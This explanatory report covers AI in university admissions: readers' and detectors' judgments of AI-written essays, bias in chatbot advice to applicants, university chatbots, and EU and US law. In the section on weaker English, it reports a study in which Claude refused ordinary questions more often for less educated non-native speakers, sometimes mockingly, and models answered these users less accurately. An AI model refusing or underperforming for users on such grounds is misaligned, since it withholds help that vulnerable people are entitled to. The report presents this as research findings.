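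The admissions office had not used a detector or systematically enforced its ban, so any penalty must have come from readers' own impressions. In the exercise with 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written, the officers also rated how likely each essay was to be AI-written. Their ratings had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen AI-written essay had a 70% chance of getting a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement would give 1. One of the five officers gave almost every essay the same rating, which lowered the figure.

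About 68% of the essays that officers placed on the AI side of the scale were AI-written, and about 70% of those on the human side were human-written. These figures imply that the officers suspected roughly seven in ten AI-written essays and a third of the human-written ones. About one suspicion in three was wrong in the experiment, but in a real applicant pool the proportion would depend on how many essays were AI-written. With the same error rates, more than half of suspicions would be wrong if 29% of essays were AI-written, as in 2025, and more than four in five if 9% were, as in 2023. Officers may suspect fewer essays in ordinary reading than when asked to look for AI.

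Readers' quality ratings were about 0.1 points lower for each step up the six-point suspicion scale, even after adjustment for the LLM's assessment of quality and the applicant's background. Whether GPTZero had classed the essay as AI-written made no detectable difference once suspicion was in the model. These data suggest that the lower ratings are tied to the reader's suspicion, whether or not it is correct, so applicants who write unaided in a style that reminds the reader of a chatbot would be marked down too.

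### Detectors and non-native writers

Human readers are unreliable, but AI detectors may not be fairer. The best-known evidence comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-written, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many of the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller English vocabulary tend to choose predictable words.

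Isley and colleagues looked for the same pattern among international applicants and those who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores, and found no evidence of it. Both results can be right, since GPTZero in 2026 is a different product from the detectors of early 2023, and applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write more fluent English than the average TOEFL candidate. Their essays were also fairly long, at 250 to 500 words.

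The newer result is good evidence against large differences between groups but weaker evidence against small ones. GPTZero wrongly flagged only about 30 applicants in the three years before ChatGPT, too few to show a difference if, for example, it flagged international applicants one and a half times as often as others. The researchers also could not check whether the detector missed more AI use in one group than in another, because nobody knew which of the later applicants had really used AI. Detectors may still get individual cases wrong. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reported on writers who said that editors' detection tools had falsely accused them.

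### Equal error rates, unequal effects

An AI detector with the same error rates in every group can still flag more applicants from one group than another if their rates of AI use differ. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI users and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, whatever their nationality, and a programme has 1,000 domestic applicants, 40% of whom use AI, and 1,000 international applicants, 70% of whom do. On average, the detector would flag 372 domestic applicants and 636 international ones.

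| | Domestic | International |
|---|---|---|
| AI users flagged | 360 | 630 |
| Non-users wrongly flagged | 12 | 6 |
| Total flagged | 372 | 636 |
| Share of those flagged who did not use AI | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of those cleared who did use AI | 6.4% | 19.2% |

If the university rejects everyone flagged, 63% of domestic applicants and 36% of international ones remain under consideration, an impact ratio of 0.58. Someone who judges fairness by equal treatment would defend this policy, since the rule is the same for everyone and nearly everyone flagged had broken it. The table also shows that the policy is slightly unfair to domestic applicants, because a flagged domestic applicant is more than three times as likely to be innocent as a flagged international one.

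One objection to banning AI help would remain even if detectors were more accurate, because it concerns what the ban covers. An international applicant may use a chatbot to correct English mistakes that a domestic applicant would not have made. A rich applicant can pay a consultant to rewrite an essay. The programme Isley and colleagues studied banned some human help too, but detectors don't test for it. A university that enforces only the ban on AI therefore catches applicants who use a cheap chatbot but not those who pay for expensive help.

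The same degree of AI use may also harm some applicants more than others. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, studied 81,663 applications to a selective US university between the 2019–20 and 2023–24 cycles, using application fee waivers as a sign of low income. They estimated how closely each essay resembled AI writing, from 0 to 1, by comparing its words with those of essays written before ChatGPT and essays GPT-4o wrote for the study. In 2023–24, the average was 0.10 for applicants with a fee waiver and 0.08 for the rest. About 40% of both groups showed no sign of AI, but 22.7% of the low-income applicants were in the highest category of use, compared with 18.7% of the others.

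At the threshold for that category, a score of 0.13, applicants without a fee waiver had about 11% lower odds of admission than non-users with the same credentials, while applicants with a waiver had about 22% lower odds. Measures of vocabulary, sentence length and complexity explained only 7% of the difference between the groups. One possible reason, suggested by earlier research that the paper cites, is that readers are wary of a highly polished essay when it doesn't seem to fit the rest of the file. They may therefore attribute similar writing to a good education in one applicant and to a chatbot in another.

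The average score was already between 0.03 and 0.05 before ChatGPT existed, so much of the 2024 figures is background noise, and a low score is weak evidence about any one applicant. Lee, Borchers and colleagues also counted wait-listed applicants as successes. The overall gap in success between the two income groups widened from 10.7 to 14 points after ChatGPT, but they do not claim that AI caused this, because the Supreme Court's ruling on race took effect in the same cycle and the gap had already shifted in 2022. Their comparison of users within 2023–24 avoids that problem, though low-income applicants who relied heavily on AI may have differed from other applicants in ways the data did not capture.

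### Whose writing AI essays resemble

Chatbots are trained on text in which educated writers are overrepresented, so their essays may not be class-neutral. Lee, Borchers and colleagues suggest, citing earlier research, that essays written with AI help may reproduce language habits associated with privilege. If so, poorer applicants who use a chatbot write more like richer ones, which weakens the link between income and wording that the 2021 study found. Those applicants gain if a scoring program rewards that style. The researchers found that the essays of poorer and richer applicants converged after 2023 in surface features such as word length and complexity. But among applicants with signs of AI use, those with fee waivers still wrote shorter essays with a less varied vocabulary.

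AI essays can resemble one group's essays more than another's and still not read like that group's writing. *Poor alignment and steerability of large language models* compared essays by 30,000 applicants to a selective university with essays that LLMs wrote in answer to the same questions. The essays from every model tested were distinct from the human ones. Telling a model the applicant's sex, race, home area and first-generation status hardly helped, and the resulting essays were closer to the model's other essays than to those of real applicants from the group it was supposed to imitate. A first-generation applicant who asks a chatbot to write in their voice is therefore likely to get an essay in the chatbot's usual style.

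Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, compared 1,600 applicants' essays with 1,000 written by GPT-5 mini and found that the human essays covered a much wider range of ideas. The human essays least similar to the AI ones received higher creativity ratings, and their writers had slightly higher SAT scores and college grades. The relationship with SAT scores was weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.10), so difference from AI writing would be a poor way to pick able students. A university that rewarded it would also need to check which applicants benefit, because SAT scores closely follow income.

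These changes undermine any essay scorer trained on older files. Before 2023 a polished essay was partly evidence of schooling, coaching or skill, and readers' scores reflected that. A model trained on those scores will give the same credit to polish from a chatbot, while a human reader may deduct marks for it. The machine and human scores can therefore disagree, and a rule that sends such essays to another reader adds one more guess about who wrote them.

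Applicants have little way of knowing which of these reactions to expect. Anderson, who teaches writing to low-income, first-generation applicants, points out in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (2026) that the Common App treats AI-generated content as fraud while some colleges allow AI for proofreading or developing ideas. Someone applying to five colleges may face five policies, and colleges rarely disclose how they detect AI. Anderson cites a College Board study in which private schools were more than twice as likely as public ones to both permit AI and have a policy on it. His students have mostly taught themselves to use AI, and some study how chatbots write so that their own essays won't sound AI-generated.

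## Chatbots that advise applicants

Many applicants now ask a chatbot where to apply. If the chatbot never mentions a university, that university loses a possible applicant without knowing it. Researchers have compared what chatbots suggest to people of different sexes, nationalities and incomes, and have tested whether some people get worse answers to the same question.

### Where chatbots tell students to apply

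For *Where Should I Study?* (2025), Shailya, Mishra and colleagues wrote 360 short requests for advice, one for each combination of 40 nationalities, three genders (male, female and transgender) and three economic classes (high, moderate and low). In each request, a final-year undergraduate asks for three universities with a master's programme "where I have a good chance of acceptance". They sent every request ten times to three small open models: Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral.

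Between 52% and 80% of the suggestions were for universities in the United States or the United Kingdom. These countries have only about 19% of the 1,503 universities in the QS World University Rankings, the commercial league table the study used as its list. Some tilt towards them is defensible, since the students wrote in English and many people do go abroad for a master's. But the models also often repeated the same suggestions. Gemma named only 96 different universities, while Llama named 481. When told only a student's nationality, Llama most often suggested the University of Edinburgh to Americans, Britons, Chinese, Nigerians, Indians and Cubans alike. For most of these nationalities, Gemma usually suggested Oxford, which is a poor fit for an applicant who wants a good chance of getting in.

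The standing of the suggested universities depended on the student's class. Shailya and colleagues gave each university a reputation score of

(1200 − rank) ÷ 1199,

so the top-ranked university scores 1. A university ranked 1,200th or lower, or missing from the ranking, scores 0.

| Student's class | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Moderate | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
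| Low | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Mistral's score fell by 41%, from 0.96 for high-class students to 0.57 for low-class students. If all its suggestions were in the ranking, these scores correspond to average ranks of about 44 and 514. But Mistral could also have reached 0.57 by suggesting the same elite universities it suggested to high-class students six times in ten and unranked ones the other four. The published averages fit both patterns, which would mean quite different things to a student. When class was the only detail in the request, Mistral most often suggested Stanford to high-class students and the University of Texas at Austin, which is also well known, to low-class students.

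A student who is short of money may well want a cheaper course, so some difference between the classes is reasonable. Shailya and colleagues object that many leading universities offer scholarships, and that the models filter out these options before the student sees them. The request supports their objection, because the student asked about the chance of acceptance, not cost. However, the request gave no grades, so the models could only guess the applicant's strength from class, nationality and gender. The drop is also the opposite of what happened when small models from the same three families decided whom to admit and favoured low-SES applicants.

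Gender affected the subjects that the models suggested. They steered men towards engineering and computer science, women towards social sciences and development studies, and transgender students towards gender studies and social work. The evidence is strongest for transgender students. When gender was the only detail given, Gemma and Llama most often suggested gender studies to them and Mistral most often suggested social work, whereas Mistral most often suggested computer science to both men and women. Women and transgender students still received many suggestions in social policy when the request described an engineering background, a distinction and good internships. A mention of being transgender in a three-line request could be read as a statement of interest, but that reading is much less plausible when the student gives this background.

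These models are small and, by 2026, old, but researchers have found similar patterns in larger ones. *Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland* (Kartholy, Panchal and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Smith (2024), who gave chatbots identical academic profiles for students of different races. ChatGPT was more likely to recommend science and engineering subjects to Hispanic and Asian students than to Black or white ones, and Claude suggested colleges with lower SAT scores and salaries to Black students. The paper also cites a test by Wang and colleagues (2023) with more than 200 college students, who often preferred a career recommender that took their gender into account over one that was fairer and more accurate. The students turned down careers dominated by the other sex even when those careers suited their interests. If developers tune a chatbot on users'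 ratings, preferences like these could teach it to stereotype.

Shailya and colleagues also publish combined scores, which deserve less weight than the counts. One component, "accessibility", equals e^(−λ*d*), where *d* is the distance in kilometres between the capitals of the student's country and the university's. The researchers chose λ themselves, setting it at 0.0001 for high-class students, 0.0005 for moderate and 0.001 for low. A university 5,000 km away therefore scores 0.61 for a high-class student and 0.007 for a low-class one, regardless of its fees or financial aid. Gemma's average accessibility score for high-class students is 0.125, below the formula's minimum of about 0.135 for any two places on Earth, so some suggestions probably counted as zero.

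The paper also gives Llama two overall scores for the same request, 0.39 and 0.58. Both are the sum of the same two components, divided by three for the first score and by two for the second. Mistral's overall score of 0.46 lies between them, so which model looks better depends on the divisor.

### Asking for options closer to home

Applicants can try to correct the bias in a chatbot's recommendations by changing their prompt. Shailya and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that asked for universities "regionally accessible from my location". Each cell in the table shows the figure before and after they added the sentence.

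| | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different universities named | 96 → 129 | 481 → 382 | 229 → 257 |
| Countries | 22 → 37 | 61 → 60 | 27 → 43 |
| Average reputation score | 0.59 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.54 | 0.74 → 0.50 |

Gemma and Mistral suggested universities in more countries than before. Llama named fewer different universities, although the researchers recorded about twice as many suggestions from it (26,794, up from 13,176). These counts are rough, because three suggestions for each of 3,600 requests should have totalled 10,800.

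Reputation scores fell in all three models. This is not necessarily worse advice for someone who asked to stay near home, since the nearest universities in many of the 40 countries rank low or not at all. But a student who wants a strong university nearby would have to check whether the chatbot had overlooked one.

The results for individual countries were erratic. Nigerian universities began to appear in Gemma's and Mistral's suggestions, and Ghanaian ones in Gemma's. Llama's coverage scores for Germany, Italy and Japan fell to zero. All three models' scores fell to zero for South Africa and were zero for India and Brazil with either request. The profiles included students from all six countries with zero scores, and universities in their own countries are the most accessible to them.

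A zero on this measure means that a model named no ranked university in the country, or only the lowest-ranked one. Llama had named one of India's 46 ranked universities in reply to the original request. A model able to list universities in 60 countries could probably name more than one in India. Some names may not have been counted because their spelling differed from the ranking's, for example where a model used an abbreviation. If so, the models' advice to Indian students was better than the scores suggest.

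### How much the chatbot knows about the student

The students in these requests gave their class and nationality but, in the basic version, nothing about their schoolwork. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, researchers in Poland tested how much this missing information matters. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, played a school counsellor with 15 years' experience. They read short descriptions of American school pupils and answered each question by choosing one of four options, scored from 1 to 4.

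The researchers wrote 15 versions of every description, identical except for a label. "A student" was the control, and the other 14 labels gave a race and sex, an income level or an immigrant background. They also varied the descriptions across nine levels of detail, from the label alone to a record of grades and attendance. With ten counselling situations, ten descriptions for each combination and three questions per situation, the six models produced 243,000 answers. The researchers measured bias as the average rating with a label minus the average rating for the control.

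The main analysis pooled the six models and covered the six situations in which the three questions gave consistent results. After a correction for the number of tests, the label made a statistically significant difference in 111 (14.7%) of the 756 comparisons with the control.

Income mattered most, especially in advice about life after school. The college counselling questions were about which kind of college to recommend, the student's potential and their likely career. When the models had only the label, they rated low-income students 0.42 below the control and affluent students 0.47 above it. The gap of 0.89 is about 30% of the range of possible answers. Race did not follow the same pattern. On the same questions, again with only the label, the models rated both Asian and African American women more than a third of a point above the control. The result for African American women is the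 opposite of what research on teachers has found.

More concrete descriptions made the differences much smaller. Ignoring whether a label helped or hurt, the average difference from the control was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with grades and attendance. For the income labels, it fell from 0.31 with the label alone to 0.08 with an average student's record. This is probably because a model given only "low-income student" has to rely on what tends to accompany that phrase in its training text, while the label adds little once the model also has a grade average of 2.8 and 88% attendance. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't ask for grades as a sensible human counsellor would.

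This is a good reason for applicants to give a chatbot their grades, subjects, budget and willingness to move, and for developers to make a chatbot ask for those details before it recommends anything. The extra information may not be enough, though, since the models still suggested stereotyped subjects when the request included an engineering background. A student's record constrains a choice among four ratings far more than a choice of three universities and programmes from thousands.

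The experiment also produced exceptions. DeepSeek Reasoner rated labelled students 0.29 above the control on average, even when given an average student's record. In another question, the models judged whether a student's difficulties came from a lack of effort or from outside causes. With a vague but favourable description, they blamed immigrant students 0.25 points more than the control. With an average record, the bias reversed, and they blamed immigrant students 0.30 points less.

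The measure has a weakness because it compares each group with an unlabelled student, not with the other groups. If a model rated every labelled group 0.3 points above "a student", the average bias would be 0.3, even though no group had an advantage over another. Something similar happened with vague negative descriptions such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", where the models rated nearly every labelled group above the unlabelled student. Part of the fall from 0.19 to 0.07 may therefore not reflect smaller gaps between groups.

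A smaller label effect does not make the advice good. A model that treats every grade average of 2.8 alike does not account for the school where the pupil earned it. The experiment included no real students, so it could not show whether fuller descriptions lead people to universities that suit them better.

The choice of chatbot may matter as much as the amount of detail. For GPT-5.2, 13 of the 14 labels made no statistically significant difference. Grok 4.1 Fast penalised low-income and working-class students the most and favoured affluent ones the most.

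### Weaker English and less schooling

Telling a chatbot more about the user can also make its answers worse if the user left school early or speaks English as a second language. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,000 were science exam questions and 817 tested common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, country and command of English. The researchers compared the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 with those the same models gave without a biography.

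On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users with little schooling and for non-native speakers. On the science questions, the models were more accurate overall and the drops were smaller, though GPT-4's drops could have been due to chance. Accuracy fell most when the biography described a non-native speaker with little schooling. Among highly educated users, country made almost no difference to the accuracy of GPT-4 or Llama 3, but Claude did worse for users from Iran.

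Claude also declined to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% when it was given no user biography. The other two models refused these users no more often than they did without a biography. Refusals counted as failures to answer correctly, so they explain part of Claude's lower accuracy. The researchers judged about 44% of the refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. In one, Claude told the user that the terminology seemed to lie outside their experience in a "small village". Claude often answered the refused questions correctly for other users.

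Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes. The training text may contain the common prejudice that non-native speakers are less intelligent. The people who rate answers during tuning may also reward replies that match their existing beliefs, which could teach a model to tell less educated users what they expect to hear.

The set-up exaggerates the problem, because an LLM wrote most of the biographies, which the researchers accept are caricatures, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a life story. The study also used models from 2024 and asked them nothing about universities. But some chatbots now store facts from earlier conversations and use them in later ones. The teenager who told UCAS that a typical question would begin "Based on everything you know about me" was relying on that memory. Such a chatbot might have a record of a parent's job or a failed exam even if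 the applicant mentioned neither that day.

A chatbot's replies can also change with the way someone writes, even without a biography. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for writing help that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and had an LLM translate each one into English at several levels of proficiency, set separately for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. They sent 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Another LLM rated the replies from 1 to 5. It was also given a good translation of the original request so that it could judge whether the reply met the user's actual need.

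For each quality of English that the researchers kept in their analysis, a one-step improvement on a four-level scale raised the rating of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points, or 0.12 to 0.42 points from the weakest level to the strongest. The gap for one quality is modest, but someone who writes poor English is usually weak in several at once. The LLM's ratings had a correlation of only 0.55 with human ratings of 100 replies, which is adequate for an average over many thousands of replies but not for judging a single one.

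The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their replies, but they did mirror the vocabulary and organisation of the request. An applicant who asks for help with a personal statement in halting English may therefore get a draft that is correctly spelled but plainer and less well organised than the one a fluent applicant gets. In the research on essays in the last section, low-income applicants who showed signs of using AI still wrote with a less varied vocabulary than richer ones. Mirroring could be part of the reason.

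Some of the effect may have little to do with English, because "content" covers how fully the request develops its idea, and a vague request tends to get a vague reply in any language. Zhou and colleagues tested only the first reply. A user might close the gap with follow-up questions, but that would take more time and effort. They also simulated the errors of Chinese speakers, and speakers of other languages make different errors.

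### Universities' own chatbots

A university's own chatbot has a narrower job than ChatGPT. It answers questions about deadlines, documents, fees and courses, and can take the answers from official text. Chatbots built on LLMs commonly do this by retrieval. A program searches the university's pages for relevant passages and gives them to the model to write a reply from. Such answers leave less room for stereotypes, because the correct answer to "When is the deadline?" is the same for every applicant to a course.

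Pounce, the chatbot that Georgia State University launched in 2016, works without an LLM. Staff wrote answers to about 250 common questions, and the software sends whichever one best matches a student's text message. If a good match seems too unlikely, it emails the question to a staff member, whose reply is texted to the student and added to the stored answers. Within the first few months there were more than a thousand. Pounce also reminds students about unfinished tasks, such as a missing transcript or a financial aid form.

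Georgia State tested Pounce that year in a randomised trial with 7,489 admitted students, about half of whom received the texts. Among the 1,948 who had already said they were coming, 84.6% of those without the texts enrolled, and the texts raised that figure by 3.3 percentage points. The texts had essentially no effect on students who had not yet committed. The effect on enrolment was similar for men and women, across racial groups, and for first-generation and other students, though first-generation students may have gained more from the help with financial aid.

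The similarity between groups is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only about a third of the committed students were first-generation. By a rough calculation from the published standard error, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them and the other students only if the true difference was nine or ten points, almost three times the overall effect. The trial also left out anyone without an American mobile number, which must have excluded many applicants from abroad.

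Two later trials covered students already at the university. Page, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Conditions under which college students can be responsive to text-based nudging*, found that the texts worked best for urgent tasks with clear consequences. One such task was a check of financial aid details, which falls disproportionately on low-income students. At Georgia State's two-year colleges, only 22% of students selected for the check completed it without the texts, and the texts raised that share by about eight points. General encouragement to see an adviser did little, and neither trial found any effect on grades. The effects were much the same at the two-year colleges as on the main campus, although students at the two-year colleges had much lower high school grades (an average of 2.8 against 3.5), so the benefits were evidently not confined to well-prepared students.

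The university also built a version for particular courses. *Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,568 students in a government course and 915 in microeconomics. The chatbot raised the share of students who earned an A or a B by four percentage points, from 61%. In a 2022 press release on PR Newswire, the vendor had promised "the biggest gains" for first-generation students. In the full results, these students gained slightly more than others, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The clearest difference was by sex, and it appeared only in microeconomics, where women with the chatbot finished seven points higher than women without it and men gained nothing. Meyer and colleagues link the women's gain partly to more tutoring and more completed assignments, but no one has shown why men did not respond similarly.

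All these trials measured the effect of receiving the texts, and most of the texts were reminders. In 2016 the average student received 43 messages from Pounce and fewer than two automatic answers to questions. If the reminders helped every group equally but the answers were worse for some groups, the difference would be hard to detect in the enrolment figures.

Bias could enter such a chatbot at several points even if every stored answer is correct. The first stored answers cover the questions that staff expect, so an applicant with an unusual foreign qualification is less likely to find an answer. The software matches questions by their wording, so a question in weak English may score below the cut-off and wait until office hours, or score too highly against the wrong answer. During the pilot of the course chatbot, the software often mistook questions about coursework deadlines for questions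 about administrative deadlines. A teaching assistant caught such errors by reading every reply each day. A university that relies on the software's confidence scores would miss wrong answers that score highly. It could check its logs to see whether some groups wait longer or get more wrong answers.

Chatbots that write their own replies carry a further risk, because they may add advice that no official page contains. Kartholy and colleagues built a prototype of such a chatbot to help new engineering students at the University of Maryland choose among 22 programmes. They collected text from the university's web pages, added keywords by hand and attached the result to each question before sending it to Mistral Medium, a larger model than the one in the study of 360 profiles. They instructed the model to act as an academic adviser and to avoid words such as "usually" and "typically", which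 often introduce stereotypes.

The team tested the chatbot with 75 questions and scored the replies themselves from 1 to 10. Accuracy averaged 9.09 with the model set to vary its wording, and 9.76 over three rounds with the variation turned off. Official text did not prevent every mistake. The chatbot told one student interested in biomedical engineering that Maryland had no dedicated programme in the subject, although it has one. The reply scored 3 for accuracy but 8 for personalisation. An applicant who believed it might have ruled out the university.

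Kartholy and colleagues searched the replies for references to demographic groups followed by words such as "typically", "usually", "better" or "worse". They found none and reported a bias rate of 0%. But they had told the model not to use some of those words, so the test mainly showed that the model followed instructions. The student disclosed something about their identity in only eight of the 75 questions. Even if a perfect test found no bias in eight replies, up to about 31% of such replies could still be biased. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small, that the word search could miss subtler bias and that their own scoring may have been biased.

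A paired audit would have taken little more work. The team could have written several versions of each question, changing the student's sex or background or rewriting it in a learner's English, and then compared which of the 22 programmes the chatbot recommended. This comparison would also reveal a chatbot that recommends computer engineering to men and bioengineering to women, even if both answers were equally polite and neither used the word "typically".

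## What the law requires of these systems

The European Union regulates AI by its use. The strictest part of its AI law would cover a program that scores university applications, but not a university chatbot that recommends computer engineering to men and bioengineering to women. The law will require developers to look for bias in their data. The United States has no federal law on admissions software and relies on a general ban on racial discrimination. Since 2023, that ban has also limited what a university can do about a bias it finds.

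### Which systems the EU covers

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these systems, including those intended "to determine access or admission" to educational institutions at any level. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of examples, includes software that evaluates applications, transcripts and test scores, even if its recommendation only has the potential to influence the decision. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the rules just because a person approves each decision. GRADE, which determined how much attention an applicant got, would almost certainly have qualified as high-risk.

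A listed system can still be exempt if it does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions or only prepares for an assessment. The Commission's examples include software that translates documents, extracts data from them or flags duplicate applications. Tools that check a committee's decisions afterwards are also exempt, so a university could use AI to audit its selectors without taking on the high-risk duties. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the text of Article 6 in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance, so a model that predicts who will be admitted or graduate is profiling people.

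Some tools are harder to classify. A program that summarises recommendation letters helps to organise a file, but it also determines what the reader sees. The European Commission leaves plagiarism checks on homework out of the high-risk category because they don't monitor students during a test. An AI detector used on admissions essays seems similar, but it probably belongs in the high-risk category if a flag leads to rejection, because it then helps to determine admission. The Commission's examples and its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, do not bind the courts.

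According to the Commission, an ordinary information chatbot is not high-risk because it gives general guidance about requirements and programmes, not personalised recommendations that could influence an admissions decision. Platforms that suggest courses and universities to school pupils are not high-risk either, because they inform the pupil's own choice. On that reasoning, ChatGPT is not high-risk when a teenager asks it where to apply, even though small models have suggested lower-ranked universities to students described as poor. The main duty on chatbots is to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and a later amendment did not postpone it (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

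The program at St George's might have fallen outside the EU AI Act even if the school had been in the EU, because Franglen set its weights by hand. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to generate its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A model that learned the same penalties from the same admissions files would be high-risk under the Act.

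### What developers and universities must do

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the definitions. A university that builds its own essay reader would be both provider and deployer. Vendors outside the EU are also covered if they sell in the EU or if people there use the system's output.

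Providers must examine their training data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current wording. Providers must also state what they assume the data measure, which for a model trained on past admissions would, if stated accurately, be selectors' decisions. They must pay particular attention to cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as GRADE's would have if the department had retrained it. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess.

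Article 10 sets no minimum impact ratio and does not specify which measure of fairness to use. Two providers could therefore examine the same files, one comparing selection rates and the other true positive rates, and reach opposite conclusions about whether there was bias to correct.

These rules fit LLMs less well. A company that builds an essay scorer on another firm's model can examine its own sample essays but not the web text the model learned from. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the two firms to agree in writing what information and technical access the model's supplier will provide. A university that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker must then share known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product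 is not to be turned into a high-risk system. A sentence to that effect in the terms of use could leave the university with all the duties of a provider but little of the information it needs to meet them.

As deployers, universities have lighter duties under Article 26 than providers do. They must follow the provider's instructions, keep logs, watch for problems and report them, and tell applicants that the system is in use. They must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Public universities must assess the risks to fundamental rights before they first use a system, including which groups it is likely to affect. The amendment lets them reuse parts of the assessment that data protection law already requires. Rejected applicants will have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

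None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved the date for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Older systems may get longer, because the Act covers a system already on the market only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

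### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A provider cannot check how a model treats ethnic groups without knowing, or estimating, who belongs to them. EU data protection law generally bans processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and income are not among them, so a university can test for gaps by sex or income under the ordinary rules.

The amendment created Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data in exceptional cases, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Providers must limit access to the data, protect them with measures such as pseudonyms, record why they needed them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. Providers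 can already use this permission to prepare for the 2027 deadline.

The original Act gave this permission only to providers. Article 4a extends it to deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, so a university could also use it to check a chatbot. Checking is optional for these added groups. The extension could still matter a great deal in admissions, because the university usually holds the applicants' details and the ban on sharing makes it hard to hand them to a vendor. The ban will also make it difficult to bring in outside auditors, and a university that deletes its data after one correction will have to collect them again to test next year's model. Article 4a does not help a university that never asked about ethnicity. It also does not settle whether a provider may correct a bias by setting a different cut-off for each group. EU equality law allows member states to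 adopt measures that compensate for ethnic disadvantage, so the answer could vary by country.

### Title VI and the Harvard ruling

Title VI of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. Almost every American university receives some, if only through student aid. Title VI does not cover income or parental education. Title IX, a separate law, covers sex but exempts undergraduate admissions at private colleges.

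Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to racial preferences, sued Harvard under Title VI and the University of North Carolina under both Title VI and the Constitution. The Supreme Court ruled against both universities on 29 June 2023. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion applied strict scrutiny, which allows an institution to use race only if it has a compelling goal and the use is narrowly tailored to that goal. Roberts found the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, too vague for a court to measure. He also found their racial categories too crude, since "Asian" covers people from very different countries. And he reasoned that because the number of places is fixed, giving some applicants an advantage based on race puts others at a disadvantage.

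The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard lets universities consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, as long as any credit goes to a quality such as courage and not to race itself. The Court also warned universities not to use essays to bring back race-conscious admissions. If an LLM that scores essays gives extra points to one about overcoming racism, nobody can easily tell from the score whether the credit went to the applicant's courage or race. The university could test this by giving the model the same story with a different obstacle and comparing the scores.

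A university cannot safely use an applicant's race as an input to a predictive model, even to make its predictions more accurate. In a 2019 simulation, a race-aware algorithm was better at identifying Black students who would do well, which gives universities an educational reason to use race. But a court would probably focus on two applicants who differ only in race getting different scores.

### Measuring a bias without acting on race

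Title VI does not stop a university from counting its applicants by race. The case against Harvard depended on such data, and the experts on each side reached opposite conclusions from the same files about whether Harvard discriminated. Peter Arcidiacono, the economist for Students for Fair Admissions, left Harvard's "personal rating" out of his main model because he thought the rating was itself biased against Asian Americans. Harvard's expert, David Card, included it and found no significant penalty. In August 2025 President Trump directed the Education Department to expand its collection of admissions data, which the department then proposed to break down by race and sex.

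Correcting a bias that an audit has found can create legal risk. If a university learns that its model recommends 50% of capable applicants in one racial group and 30% in another, raising the second group's scores would mean treating people differently by race. Retraining the model carries a legal risk too. If staff compare five versions and choose the one that selects the most Black applicants, their notes are evidence that they chose it because of race.

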